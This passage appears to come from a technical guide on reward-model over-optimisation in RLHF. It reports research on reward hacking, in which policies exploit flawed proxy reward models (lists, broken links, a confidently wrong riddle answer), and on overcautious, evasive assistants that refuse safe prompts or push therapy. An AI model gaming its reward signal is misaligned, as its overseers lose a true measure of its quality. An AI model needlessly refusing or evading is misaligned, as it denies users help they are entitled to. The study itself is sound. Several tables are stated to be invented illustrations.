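Bai and colleagues varied the comparisons, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues kept the comparisons the same and varied the pretraining. A developer who can afford it should vary both. Many AI companies have several base models, and building the test reward model from a different base model costs little more than splitting the data.

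Even separate pretraining didn't remove every shared error. Something similar to the numbered-list example above happened with Anthropic's helpfulness data. About 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained lists, so the comparisons gave no sign that people favoured them. Five policies were each trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model from a different pretraining run, and for three of them, about half of the answers were then lists. The same happened with a policy trained against the average of all five scores.

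Some errors shared by both reward models come from the labels. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred responses that contained web links, even when the links didn't work. Such preferences presumably appear in both halves of the data, so both models learn to reward invented links.

Anthropic's reward models also failed on a pair of researcher-written replies about how US presidential elections work. One reply is an admission of not knowing, with a suggestion to search the web. The other is a fluent explanation with false figures, including a total of 270 electors when there are 538. The reward models strongly preferred the false explanation. Bai and colleagues suggest that this happened because the reward models had been trained only on text written by models. A second reward model trained the same way would probably make the same mistake.

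### Predicted and actual Elo scores

Bai and colleagues also ran the more rigorous test. They saved the policy at several points during training and had crowdworkers talk to two of these saved models at once, choosing the better response at every turn. They calculated Elo scores from these choices and compared them with the scores the reward model predicted. The policies improved a great deal, but significantly less than the reward model predicted.

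This test used policies from the final phase of the project, when Anthropic was retraining its models on new data about once a week. These policies differed from the split-data policies in training data, response length and other settings, so the 150,000-sample mark doesn't correspond to a point on the Elo graph.

An appendix to the paper separates the causes of the overestimate by measuring the same policies in four ways. The Elo gains below are invented to illustrate the method.

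| Measurement | Elo gain over the initial policy | Reason for the drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on held-out prompts, converted to Elo | 400 | |
| Average reward in the crowdworkers' conversations, converted to Elo | 250 | Different conversations |
| Elo calculated from the reward model's choices in those conversations | 240 | Choices in place of score sizes |
| Elo calculated from the crowdworkers' choices | 180 | People and the reward model choose differently |

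The first measurement is the score a developer sees during training. The policy receives an existing conversation and writes one more response, which the reward model scores. A gain of 400 Elo would mean that people prefer the trained policy 91% of the time.

The second measurement uses the same reward model but takes the responses from the crowdworkers' own conversations. In those conversations, the two models being compared had written all the assistant's earlier turns, whereas other models had written them in the training prompts. Any drop between the two measurements comes from the change of conversations, because the reward model is the same.

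For the third measurement, Bai and colleagues used the reward model to score both responses in each pair from those conversations, counted the higher-scoring one as the winner, and recalculated the Elo scores from these wins. This tests whether the reward model ranks responses correctly but exaggerates how far apart they are. The team also suspected that large score differences don't add up correctly. If A scores two points above B and B scores two above C, the four-point gap between A and C implies that people will prefer A 98% of the time, but the true figure may be lower.

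The final measurement uses the crowdworkers' choices in place of the reward model's. Both sets of choices now cover the same pairs of responses, so any remaining difference is a disagreement about which response is better.

In the real results, using different conversations explained a significant proportion of the gap, while using choices instead of scores made no significant difference. In the invented example, using different conversations accounts for 150 of the 220 missing Elo points.

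Bai and colleagues call this part of the gap distributional shift. It is a shift in the conversations the policy has to continue, which differs from the usual problem of a policy producing responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. Better training prompts might reduce it, even with the same reward model. The split-data check would not detect it, because both reward models score responses to the same held-out prompts.

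The last step probably exaggerates the reward model's faults. A reward model always picks the response with the higher score, even when the difference is tiny, while people's choices vary. Suppose one policy's response is truly one point better in 80% of pairs and one point worse in the other 20%. A perfect reward model picks that policy 80% of the time, which gives it a lead of 241 Elo points. People pick the better response in each pair only 73% of the time, so they choose that policy in 64% of pairs. This gives it a lead of only 99 points, even though the reward model made no mistakes. The reward model's average score difference, 0.6 points, converts to 104 Elo points, which is much closer to the human result. A developer repeating this analysis should therefore compare people's choices with average scores as well as with the reward model's choices.

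### Calibration at high scores

Even with these corrections, the Elo results show why developers should be suspicious of very high scores. Bai and colleagues say that their reward models become less calibrated as scores rise, and point to a graph of accuracy against the score difference between two responses. That graph combines pairs from all parts of the scale, so a pair scoring 0 and 1 counts the same as a pair scoring 3 and 4, and it doesn't directly show how well calibrated the models are at high scores.

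A second graph includes only pairs in which both responses score above some threshold. As the threshold rises, the reward model agrees with the crowdworkers less often. Bai and colleagues give three reasons: good responses are harder to tell apart, the training data contains few of them, and two high-scoring responses usually have similar scores.

The last of these is expected even from a well-calibrated reward model. If two responses score 3.0 and 3.2, the model predicts that people will prefer the second 55% of the time, so it should be right on only about 55% of such pairs.

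A cleaner test would group pairs of responses by both how high they score and how far apart their scores are. Among high-scoring pairs that differ by one point, people should choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time. If they choose it only 60% of the time, each point at the top of the scale corresponds to about 0.4 points of real preference, and a policy could gain two points of reward while improving by less than one.

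Anthropic's final reward model also became less accurate as the responses improved. It correctly predicted 74% of crowdworkers' choices between responses from the earliest models, 70% for responses chosen by best-of-N sampling and 67% for responses from policies trained by reinforcement learning. The crowdworkers may have been less consistent on the better responses, as labellers were in OpenAI's summarization experiment, so the reward model isn't necessarily the cause of the decline.

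Scarce data is still a good reason to expect over-optimisation, because PPO moves the policy towards the scores for which the reward model has seen the fewest examples. On harmlessness, an early policy already scored in the upper tail of the training data.

### Why reward grows with the square root of KL divergence

In the same experiments, Bai and colleagues noticed that reward rose almost linearly with the square root of KL divergence. A policy that has gained one point of reward at 4 nats should therefore have gained about two at 16 nats and three at 36.

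Their explanation starts with a small change to the policy. Suppose the initial policy gives response *i* the probability $p_i$, and training multiplies this by $1+\varepsilon a_i$. Here $a_i$ is positive for responses that become more likely and negative for those that become less likely, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that sets the size of the change. The probabilities must still sum to one, so $\sum p_i a_i = 0$.

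If response *i* has reward $r_i$, the average reward changes by

$$\Delta R = \sum_i p_i(1+\varepsilon a_i)r_i - \sum_i p_i r_i = \varepsilon \sum_i p_i a_i r_i$$

Doubling $\varepsilon$ therefore doubles the gain in reward. For KL divergence, the approximation $\log(1+z) \approx z - z^2/2$ gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_i p_i(1+\varepsilon a_i)\log(1+\varepsilon a_i) \approx \varepsilon\sum_i p_i a_i + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\sum_i p_i a_i^2 = \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\sum_i p_i a_i^2$$

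The term in $\varepsilon$ disappears because the $p_i a_i$ add up to zero. Doubling the change therefore quadruples the KL divergence, so the gain in reward is proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. This holds only if some small change to the starting policy can raise the reward. Otherwise, the gain would have no term in $\varepsilon$ either.

For example, suppose a policy gives a good answer worth one point half the time and a bad answer worth nothing the other half.

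| Chance of a good answer | Gain in reward | KL in nats | Gain divided by √KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.05 | 0.0050 | 0.71 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.0201 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.40 | 0.3681 | 0.66 |

The last column would be constant if the relation were exact. It falls only slightly, even when the policy has changed a lot.

The same algebra gives the slope of the line. If σ is the standard deviation of the rewards under the initial policy, and ρ is the correlation between the changes $a_i$ and the rewards $r_i$, then

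$$\Delta R \approx \rho\,\sigma\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

The slope is steepest when training changes probabilities strictly in proportion to reward. Changes unrelated to reward lower ρ and so flatten the line.

Bai and colleagues took the straight line as a sign that most of their training stayed within the range where this approximation works. That is hard to accept literally, because the approximation assumes that probabilities barely change, and at 10 nats a typical response is already about 22,000 times as probable as before.

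A different calculation shows how the line can continue much further. The policy that best balances reward against a KL penalty of strength β multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. If the initial policy's rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, this moves the whole curve up by σ²/β and leaves its width unchanged. The KL divergence is σ²/(2β²). Eliminating β gives

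$$\Delta R = \sigma\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

This holds for both large and small changes. With σ = 1, the best possible gain is 2 points at 2 nats, 4 points at 8 nats and 6 points at 18 nats.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, found the exact gain in reward for any distribution of rewards. It is β times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the initial and trained policies. When rewards follow a bell curve, the two divergences are equal, which gives the square-root formula. Real rewards don't follow a perfect bell curve, so a plot of reward against the square root of the KL divergence should be only roughly straight.

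Bai and colleagues also guessed that the line might be an upper limit on reward. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* proves that it is, provided that extreme rewards are no more common than in a bell curve. In that case, no improvement to the training algorithm can beat the limit. Reward can grow faster if the initial policy occasionally produces responses with extremely high scores.

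PPO usually achieves much less than the best possible reward for a given KL divergence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found this gap on summarization and safety tasks at every KL divergence they tested, while best-of-N sampling came close to the best possible reward. The slope formula predicts such a gap if PPO makes many changes that have little to do with reward.

### A straight line says nothing about quality

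A developer can still use the relation to plan a run, because the early part of the line gives a rough forecast of the score at a larger KL divergence. Bai and colleagues also hoped to use a small model's run, which takes less compute, to predict the results for a large model, because policies of different sizes had roughly parallel lines when they shared a reward model. They suggested that departures from the line might reveal unexpected behaviour.

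However, the derivation doesn't require the reward to measure anything useful. If a developer replaced the reward model with one that gave every possible response a fixed random number drawn from a bell curve, a policy that could learn those numbers would show the same straight-line rise in reward without giving better answers.

Errors in a real reward model add to the score in the same way. Afrin and Shihab proved that when a developer picks the best of K responses, the average amount by which the score overstates quality can grow as fast as the square root of log K. KL divergence for this kind of sampling is roughly log K, so real improvement and exploited errors can follow the same curve, and the score alone doesn't show how much of the gain comes from each.

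In Gao and colleagues' experiments with a simulated human judge, the proxy reward eventually grew roughly in line with the square root of KL divergence, while the gold reward peaked and then fell. The square-root trend was unreliable even for forecasting the proxy reward, which had a bend at low KL divergence and was hard to predict at higher values.

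## Estimating where quality peaks: the simulated-judge experiments

A developer who could predict where quality peaks would know roughly how long to train, but finding a formula for the peak takes many measurements. Distinguishing a 65% win rate from a 70% one takes about 700 human comparisons. If each measurement needs that many, a single graph covering ten reward models at ten points each needs 70,000 comparisons. In October 2022, Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human judges with a large, fixed reward model and treated its score as true quality.

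### The procedure

The gold model was InstructGPT's 6B reward model. The experiment ran as follows:

1. A policy wrote pairs of responses to prompts of the kind used for InstructGPT.
2. The gold model scored both responses in each pair, and the higher-scoring one counted as preferred.
3. Proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters learned from these labels.
4. Best-of-N sampling or PPO optimised a policy against one of the proxies.
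5. The gold model scored the policy's responses throughout but had no influence on the optimisation.

Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 comparisons and held back a tenth to test the proxies. Most policies had 1.2B parameters. They ran PPO without a KL penalty because the penalty had not raised the gold score at any given KL divergence.

One large pool of responses per prompt is enough to calculate best-of-N results for every N smaller than the pool. For example, a pool of four responses contains six possible pairs. Best-of-2 selects the response with the highest proxy score from three of those pairs, the second-highest from two, the third from one and the last from none. Weighting their gold scores by 3/6, 2/6, 1/6 and 0 gives the exact average for best-of-2 on that pool, with much less noise than drawing pairs at random.

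On all scores, the initial policy averages zero, and one gold point is one standard deviation of the gold scores. Because of this rescaling, a one-point gain here does not mean a 73% preference.

The paper includes the answers that best-of-N picked, using a proxy with only 12 million parameters, for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| N | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
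|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

On one question, best-of-10 selected the right answer, but selecting from more samples replaced it with a wrong answer about a tornado. The gold score averaged over many questions rises smoothly and then falls, much as human preference did in the 2020 summarization experiment, though the curve for a single question is less regular.

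### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues looked for a formula that would give the gold score *R* from the KL divergence. They worked with its square root, $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, and settled on a different form for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients α and β are fitted to each set of measurements. In both formulas, α drives the early gain and β determines how quickly further optimisation reduces it.

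Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error rather than deriving them from theory. They chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results only up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats), but it then predicted the gold scores up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at *d* = 0, so it can't be right for very small changes. Replacing log *d* with log(1 + *d*) fixes the slope, but that version extrapolated substantially worse.

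Gao and colleagues also propose an explanation for the two coefficients. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent random noise, and the gold score and the noise both follow bell curves. High proxy scores are then partly due to noise. If the noise varies as much as the gold score does, a response three points above average on the proxy is on average 1.5 points above average on gold. The gold score still rises with the proxy score, but by less. They associate this shortfall with α, which is lower than the slope of the proxy score.

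This kind of noise can't explain a falling gold score, which Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to distribution shift, an effect they associate with β. They also warn that a policy capable of deliberately manipulating its reward model might not follow these curves, though their models were too weak to test this.

### Calculating the peak

The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-N the slope is α − 2β*d*, and for reinforcement learning it is α − β − β log *d*, so the peaks are at

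$$d^*_{\text{best-of-N}} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad d^*_{\text{RL}} = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1\right)$$

Squaring *d*\* gives the KL divergence. The gold score at the peak is α²/(4β) for best-of-N and β*d*\* for reinforcement learning. (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum best-of-N score, but that is its position.)

In an invented example where best-of-N has α = 1 and β = 0.25, *d*\* is 2 and the gold score peaks at 1, at 4 nats. By the usual formula for best-of-N's KL divergence, that corresponds to an N of about 147. The gain disappears at 16 nats, which would take 24 million samples per prompt, so a developer is unlikely to get there by accident. Beirami and colleagues showed that this formula gives only an upper bound, but the recommended N doesn't change if the developer uses the same formula to fit the curve and to convert back to N.

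If α = 1 and β = 0.4 for reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at 1.8, where *d*\* is about 4.5, or about 20 nats. The gain disappears by about 148 nats. PPO can easily reach that, as the summarization policy at 250 nats showed.

The formulas also give the gain for a policy that stops before or after the peak. At *x* times *d*\*, the gain is *x*(2 − *x*) times its peak value under best-of-N and *x*(1 − log *x*) times its peak value under reinforcement learning, for any α and β.

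| KL divergence where optimisation stops | Gain kept, best-of-N | Gain kept, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the peak's | 75% | 85% |
| Half the peak's | 91% | 95% |
| Twice the peak's | 83% | 92% |
| Four times the peak's | 0% | 61% |

Stopping at half the peak's KL divergence loses less quality than continuing to twice the peak's, so a developer who is unsure of the estimate should aim below it. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of PPO steps, so reaching half the peak's KL divergence takes about 70% of the steps needed to reach the peak.

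### Reward-model size and policy size

Larger proxies reached higher gold scores, and their coefficients changed smoothly with size. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use one value of α for every proxy, with only β falling as the proxy grew. Small changes in β move the peak a long way because the peak depends on β exponentially. In the invented example, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raises its gold score from 1.8 to 3.1.

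Policy size mattered less. A 6B policy started from a higher gold score than a 1.2B policy and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Gao and colleagues had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy sooner. They tested only two sizes, so this is weak evidence for a general rule.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied newer reward models that read two responses and write which is better, instead of scoring each one. They trained policies to write short stories, using judges of 0.6B to 14B parameters to supply the preferences and a 32B judge as the gold model. Larger judges generally produced better policies, and for a 4B policy this trend continued even when the judge was larger than the policy.

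Over-optimisation still occurred. Between steps 320 and 460 of one run, the policy's Elo score from its training judge rose from 1,808 to 1,971, while its gold Elo score fell from 803 to 501. With judges that reasoned before answering, the 8B policy peaked at around step 130 and the 4B policy at around step 320. Gao and colleagues had expected larger policies to peak earlier but did not find this. These results look like that effect, although Gao and colleagues measured optimisation in KL divergence, not steps.

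A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set was a poor guide to how well it worked in training. Judges that reasoned first were more accurate than judges that answered immediately, but policies trained against them reached a lower peak gold score in seven of eight matched comparisons. In another test, training against a judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than training against a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy.

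### The amount of preference data

Gao and colleagues found that proxy reward models of every size did little better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. With 2,000 comparisons, the loss on held-out data was 0.686, barely below the 0.693 that guessing gives. Four passes over the same comparisons reduced it only to 0.684, while a single pass over 8,000 different ones reduced it to 0.655.

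Above that threshold, more data gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. However, the coefficients changed less cleanly with data than with model size, and Gao and colleagues gave no formula for the relationship.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence allowed, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

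$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

The *K* part is the square-root limit on reward described earlier, and the log *M* part has a similar origin. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* responses, and a policy can't learn which response is best among those nobody compared. If quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of *m* responses is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above average. Adding comparisons is therefore like choosing the best from a larger sample, and the returns diminish very quickly.

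Aouad and colleagues used a 70B gold model and proxies of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, paired them into 300,000 comparisons, and trained proxies on anywhere from 600 to all 300,000 of them. They then recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-N reached with each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt.

| Peak gold score grows with | Variation explained, 0.6B proxy |
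|---|---|
| √(log M) | 99.2% |
| log M | 99.0% |
| √M | 80.3% |
| M | 57.1% |

The table rules out growth in proportion to *M* or its square root, but the formulas in the first two rows fit almost equally well. The square root of the logarithm fitted significantly better with larger proxies and noiseless labels, while the plain logarithm did slightly better for the 0.6B proxy with noisy labels. For planning, both imply that each tenfold increase in data brings a modest improvement.

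In 2022, Gao and colleagues fitted the whole curve, including the decline, separately for each amount of data. Aouad and colleagues have a single formula for the height of the peak, which doesn't cover the decline. To prove that the gain is achievable, they use an ideal proxy that gives each response its expected gold score given the data. Optimising this proxy never lowers the gold score on average. Developers therefore can't use the formula to estimate how much damage they will do by optimising past the peak.

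The useful KL divergence should grow with log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons. Doubling the comparisons therefore justifies about 0.7 more nats, the same amount that doubling N adds in best-of-N sampling. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-N and a method that reweights existing responses, but they did not test PPO. PPO uses far more KL divergence for the same gain, so the 0.7-nat figure should not be applied to PPO runs.

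Gao and colleagues also used their curve to predict the effect of replacing the reward model during training. If a run of total length *d* is split into *k* equal parts, each with a freshly trained reward model and the same α and β, the predicted gold score rises by β*d* log *k* and the predicted peak moves to *k* times its original *d*. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated retraining with another simulated judge and found that for most methods the gains diminished after three rounds, so the prediction is probably too optimistic for long runs.

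### Similar curves without a separate reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether over-optimisation also occurs in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has no separate reward model, and in two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained policies of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters on OpenAI's Reddit summaries, varied the constraint on moving away from the initial policy across seven strengths, and used GPT-4 as the judge.

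All three methods showed the familiar pattern of quality rising and then falling as KL divergence grew, though IPO was less prone to it. The 1B policies began to decline almost immediately. When the KL constraint was weak, policies often did best after training on only a quarter of the data, even earlier than in Nguyen and colleagues' later tests.

Part of the cause is that comparisons contain no information about responses outside the dataset. Suppose the data contains two answers to a question, and two labellers disagree about which is better. DPO's loss is lowest when the policy gives both answers equal probability. The policy can do this by giving each a 50% chance, or by giving each a 0.1% chance and the other 99.8% to an answer that nobody has judged. In a small artificial task, Rafailov and colleagues saw all three methods move substantial probability to unseen sequences in this way.

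Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted GPT-4's win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. A quadratic in *d*, the shape of the best-of-N formula, fitted about equally well. Either formula can describe a finished experiment, but the two can predict very different peaks from early results. If a policy has gained 1.00 points at 1 nat and 1.45 at 4 nats, the reinforcement-learning formula puts the peak at about 20 nats and the best-of-N formula at about 5. A developer needs measurements close to the peak, preferably on both sides of it, before trusting either prediction.

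### From a simulated judge to people

The gold model is also a neural network with its own faults. In the riddle above, it scored the pothole answer slightly higher than the sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their results might not transfer to people because reward models' errors are correlated. Both their gold and proxy models came from the GPT-3 family. As in Anthropic's split-data check, shared faults can hide over-optimisation, so the measured peak may come later than it would with human judges.

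The stories generated in Raychev and colleagues' experiments show how misleading a peak in the gold judge's ratings can be. In one setup, 94% of the stories from the checkpoint the gold judge rated best began with the same line. A reader who saw two of those stories would notice, but the judge compared stories written for the same prompt, so it could not penalise repetition across prompts. A different model preferred that kind of policy to its rivals in only 42 of 80 comparisons.

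The simulated labels also differ from human labels in having no noise. Gao and colleagues always marked the response with the higher gold-model score as preferred, while human labellers often disagree. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether this difference matters by running the same training methods with three sources of preferences.

| Source of preferences | Variability of labels | Quality under heavy optimisation |
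|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 0.35 | Rose, then fell |
| 13 simulated annotators, with 25% of training labels flipped | 0.43 | Rose, then fell |
| GPT-4 with a single prompt | 0.10 | No decline |

Variability here means how often, on average, one label disagrees with the majority of three others. The crowdworkers' results confirm that quality rises and then falls when people supply both the training labels and the final judgement. GPT-4 with a single prompt agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other, but a developer relying on it would have concluded that training could safely continue much longer. Dubois and colleagues suggest that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, which fails sooner.

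Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found the same effect of noise when they repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with openly available models. Using a 7B gold model and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, they reproduced the benefits of larger reward models and more data. With noiseless labels, they could hardly detect over-optimisation under best-of-N, even with 12,500 samples per prompt, but it became clear once they flipped 25% of the labels. The peak in Gao and colleagues' noiseless experiment therefore probably comes later than it would with real labels.

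The coefficients don't transfer between setups either, and even a repeat of the same setup can behave differently. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models that differed only in their random seed. The one with the worst loss on held-out comparisons did not over-optimise under best-of-N, while others with better losses did. Papers can also estimate KL divergence differently. For PPO, Coste and colleagues used half the average squared logarithm of the probability ratio. This is close to the usual estimate when the policy has barely changed, but a ratio whose logarithm is 10 counts as 50. A peak in nats from their graphs therefore can't be compared directly with one from Gao and colleagues' graphs.

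A developer can still use the curve with human judges by fitting it to a few checkpoints from their own run. Suppose people prefer the policy to the initial policy 81% of the time at 4 nats and 86% of the time at 16 nats. These rates convert to score gains of 1.45 and 1.82 points, and the reinforcement-learning formula then puts the peak at about 22 nats. If the second rate were 83%, the estimate would be about 12 nats. With 700 comparisons per checkpoint, three percentage points is only about two standard errors, so the human data can't reliably distinguish the two estimates. But stopping at 12 nats when the true peak is at 22 would lose only about 4% of the gain.

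## Reading the outputs for evasiveness: the helpful-and-harmless assistant

A policy's average reward can look good even when its answers to one kind of question have become useless. Developers usually find such faults by reading the outputs. Partway through the helpful-and-harmless project, Bai and colleagues noticed that many of their policies gave the same exaggerated response to every remotely sensitive question. If a user expressed any displeasure, these policies recommended therapy and professional help.

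A single response that recommends professional help doesn't look like a failure, because that is sometimes good advice. The fault becomes obvious when someone reads the answers to twenty different complaints and finds the same advice in all of them. These answers are evasive because they avoid harm without engaging with the request or explaining any objection to it.

The project's final assistant still showed traces of evasiveness. When asked who the most beautiful person is, it replied that it was "just an AI assistant with no opinion on subjective matters like beauty". When asked whether two men should be allowed to marry, it said it had no personal opinion, then explained that every US state allows it. But it answered a question about mental illness in full. For each question, Bai and colleagues generated 17 answers and published the one that their reward model ranked in the middle, so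 these answers are typical.

### Splitting the score by type of prompt

Anthropic's reward model gave every response one score, but it had learned from both the helpfulness comparisons and the harmlessness ones, which came from red-teaming (trying to provoke a model into harmful behaviour). To find out where training was going wrong, Bai and colleagues separated the scores:

1. They plotted the reward model's scores for the responses in each set of comparisons.
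2. At intervals during training, they had the policy respond to held-out prompts of both types.
3. They compared the policy's average score on each type of prompt with the range of scores in the matching set.

The policy's average score was in the ordinary range on helpfulness prompts, but on red-teaming prompts it was in the upper tail, where the reward model had seen few examples. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and probably under-optimised helpfulness. They expected such a policy to be very difficult to provoke but not very helpful.

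A combined average would have hidden this. Suppose that 95% of the responses in each set score below 2, and the policy averages 0.5 on helpfulness prompts and 2.5 on red-teaming prompts. Its overall average of 1.5 looks unremarkable.

The check needs no new labels and helps a developer choose which outputs to read, but a score in the upper tail isn't necessarily wrong. About 42,000 of the 44,000 red-teaming comparisons came from Anthropic's first assistant, which had not been trained with reinforcement learning, whereas the team had added 52,000 comparisons of best-of-N responses to the helpfulness data. A policy that reliably refused harmful requests would probably outscore nearly all of the first assistant's responses to red-teaming, even if the reward model scored every response correctly.

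### What the red-teaming data taught

Each conversation continued from the reply the worker had picked, which in red-teaming was the more harmful of the two offered. Anthropic chose this design so that workers could push a model as far as possible into bad behaviour and expose its weaknesses.

The design was much less suitable for teaching good behaviour. Suppose a worker asks for help robbing a bank and receives two replies, a plan and an explanation of why the robbery is a bad idea. The worker marks the plan as more harmful, so the explanation counts as the better reply. But the conversation continues from the plan, so the data never shows what the assistant should do if the user argues with the explanation. The data showed the models only what to avoid. Bai and colleagues say that, beyond the first turn, their models never learned what a sophisticated response to a harmful request might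 be like.

Bai and colleagues also discarded the comparisons in which workers recorded the weakest preferences. This probably made the problem worse, though they don't discuss the connection. A curt refusal and a thoughtful one are about equally harmless, so they may have discarded many of the pairs that could have taught the model the difference.

With this data, a flat refusal is very hard to beat. A policy can score well on red-teaming prompts just by recognising harmful requests and replying with something like "I can't answer that". Recognising these prompts was easy. In a separate experiment, Bai and colleagues used a model's internal activations to measure how far a prompt was from typical helpfulness prompts. With only ten harmful examples, the largest model's detector ranked a random red-teaming prompt above a random helpfulness prompt about 94% of the time. Collecting more comparisons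 of the same kind wouldn't have helped much, because if refusing is the least harmful reply, a policy that already refuses has little left to learn.

Bai and colleagues wanted the assistant to behave more like a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps trying to talk the user out of it. They planned to collect new data in which workers would choose the best reply. In early trials, however, having to provoke harmful behaviour while choosing the least harmful reply confused some workers, who often made mistakes.

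Anthropic released the comparisons, and *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) examined about 4,200 of the conversations that counted as the more harmless of a pair.

| Preferred reply | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: refuses for safety reasons or explains the harm | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful: nonsense, repetition or failure to understand | 44.5% |
| Harmful, but less so than the alternative | 43.7% |

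Good replies were therefore rare. The acceptable group also includes plain refusals, so the share that resembles hostage negotiation must be even smaller. Nearly half the preferred replies were harmless only because the assistant did nothing useful, and a reward model trained on them may learn to reward confusion as well as refusal. The percentages are approximate because only one person labelled each conversation.

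Chehbouni and colleagues then used direct preference optimisation to train three older language models on either the helpfulness comparisons alone or the full dataset. They tested the models with XSTest, a set of prompts designed to reveal needless refusals. Many of its safe prompts contain words or topics that sound dangerous.

| Model | Safe prompts refused, helpfulness data only | Safe prompts refused, full data | Unsafe prompts refused, full data |
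|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.1% | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% | 26.0% | 62.5% |

The red-teaming data made the models refuse many safe prompts, but they still failed to refuse a large share of unsafe ones. Some responses counted as refusals were expressions of confusion, because Chehbouni and colleagues searched for key phrases such as "I'm sorry", which also appear when a model apologises for not understanding.

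Refusals also depended on which group a prompt mentioned. GPT-2 Large refused 92% of safe prompts containing the term "African American", but only 20% of those containing "older". Terms for some groups, such as "Muslim" and "Jewish", appeared more often in the red-teaming data, while "old" and "young" appeared more often in the helpfulness data. When Chehbouni and colleagues removed all training prompts with such terms, refusals fell for almost every group they tested, so the models had partly learned to refuse certain words regardless of the request.

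### One reward model for two goals

Bai and colleagues measured the conflict between the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons by training reward models on different mixtures of the two. The mixtures ranged from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%, and each contained 42,000 comparisons. Reward models trained on only one kind of comparison did far worse than chance on the other.

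A reward model that had learned nothing about helpfulness would pick the more helpful reply about half the time. A model that does much worse must consistently prefer the less helpful one. The likely reason is that people asking for help preferred replies that engaged with the request, while the red-teaming labels ranked replies higher when they didn't.

Large reward models learned both helpfulness and harmlessness from mixed data and were less sensitive to the exact proportions. In another test, Bai and colleagues increased the weight on harmlessness comparisons tenfold, which reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for the 13M reward model but by only 1.5% for the 52B one. They suggest that a large reward model may first identify the type of prompt and then apply the matching standard.

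That works when prompts clearly belong to one type, as most of Anthropic's did. Chehbouni and colleagues found that the helpfulness conversations covered subjects such as cooking, history and holidays, while the red-teaming conversations covered digital piracy, relationships and alcohol. A complaint about a partner resembles the red-teaming data in subject, where evasive replies score well, even though the user isn't trying to provoke the assistant. This may be how replies suited to dangerous requests spread to ordinary complaints.

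Bai and colleagues partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. They found that changing the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness could produce a policy that avoided almost every sensitive subject or one that nearly always engaged. But the balance only affects how often the policy engages, and the policy can't learn to negotiate from comparisons that contain hardly any examples of negotiation.

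### Over-optimisation or faulty labels?

The helpful-and-harmless paper attributes evasiveness to over-optimising for harmlessness. Eight months later, in the Constitutional AI paper, Bai and colleagues wrote that the evasiveness ultimately came from crowdworkers rewarding evasive replies to harmful inputs. On that account, the reward model predicted the workers' choices accurately, but those choices didn't match the behaviour the researchers wanted. A footnote adds that asking workers to pick the more harmful reply may also have contributed.

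If the policy was exploiting the reward model, workers following their original instructions should have started to like its replies less. If the labels were at fault, those workers should have kept preferring the later policies about as often as the score predicted. A developer could distinguish between these explanations by having workers compare replies from early and late checkpoints, first under the original instructions and then under instructions to prefer thoughtful replies.

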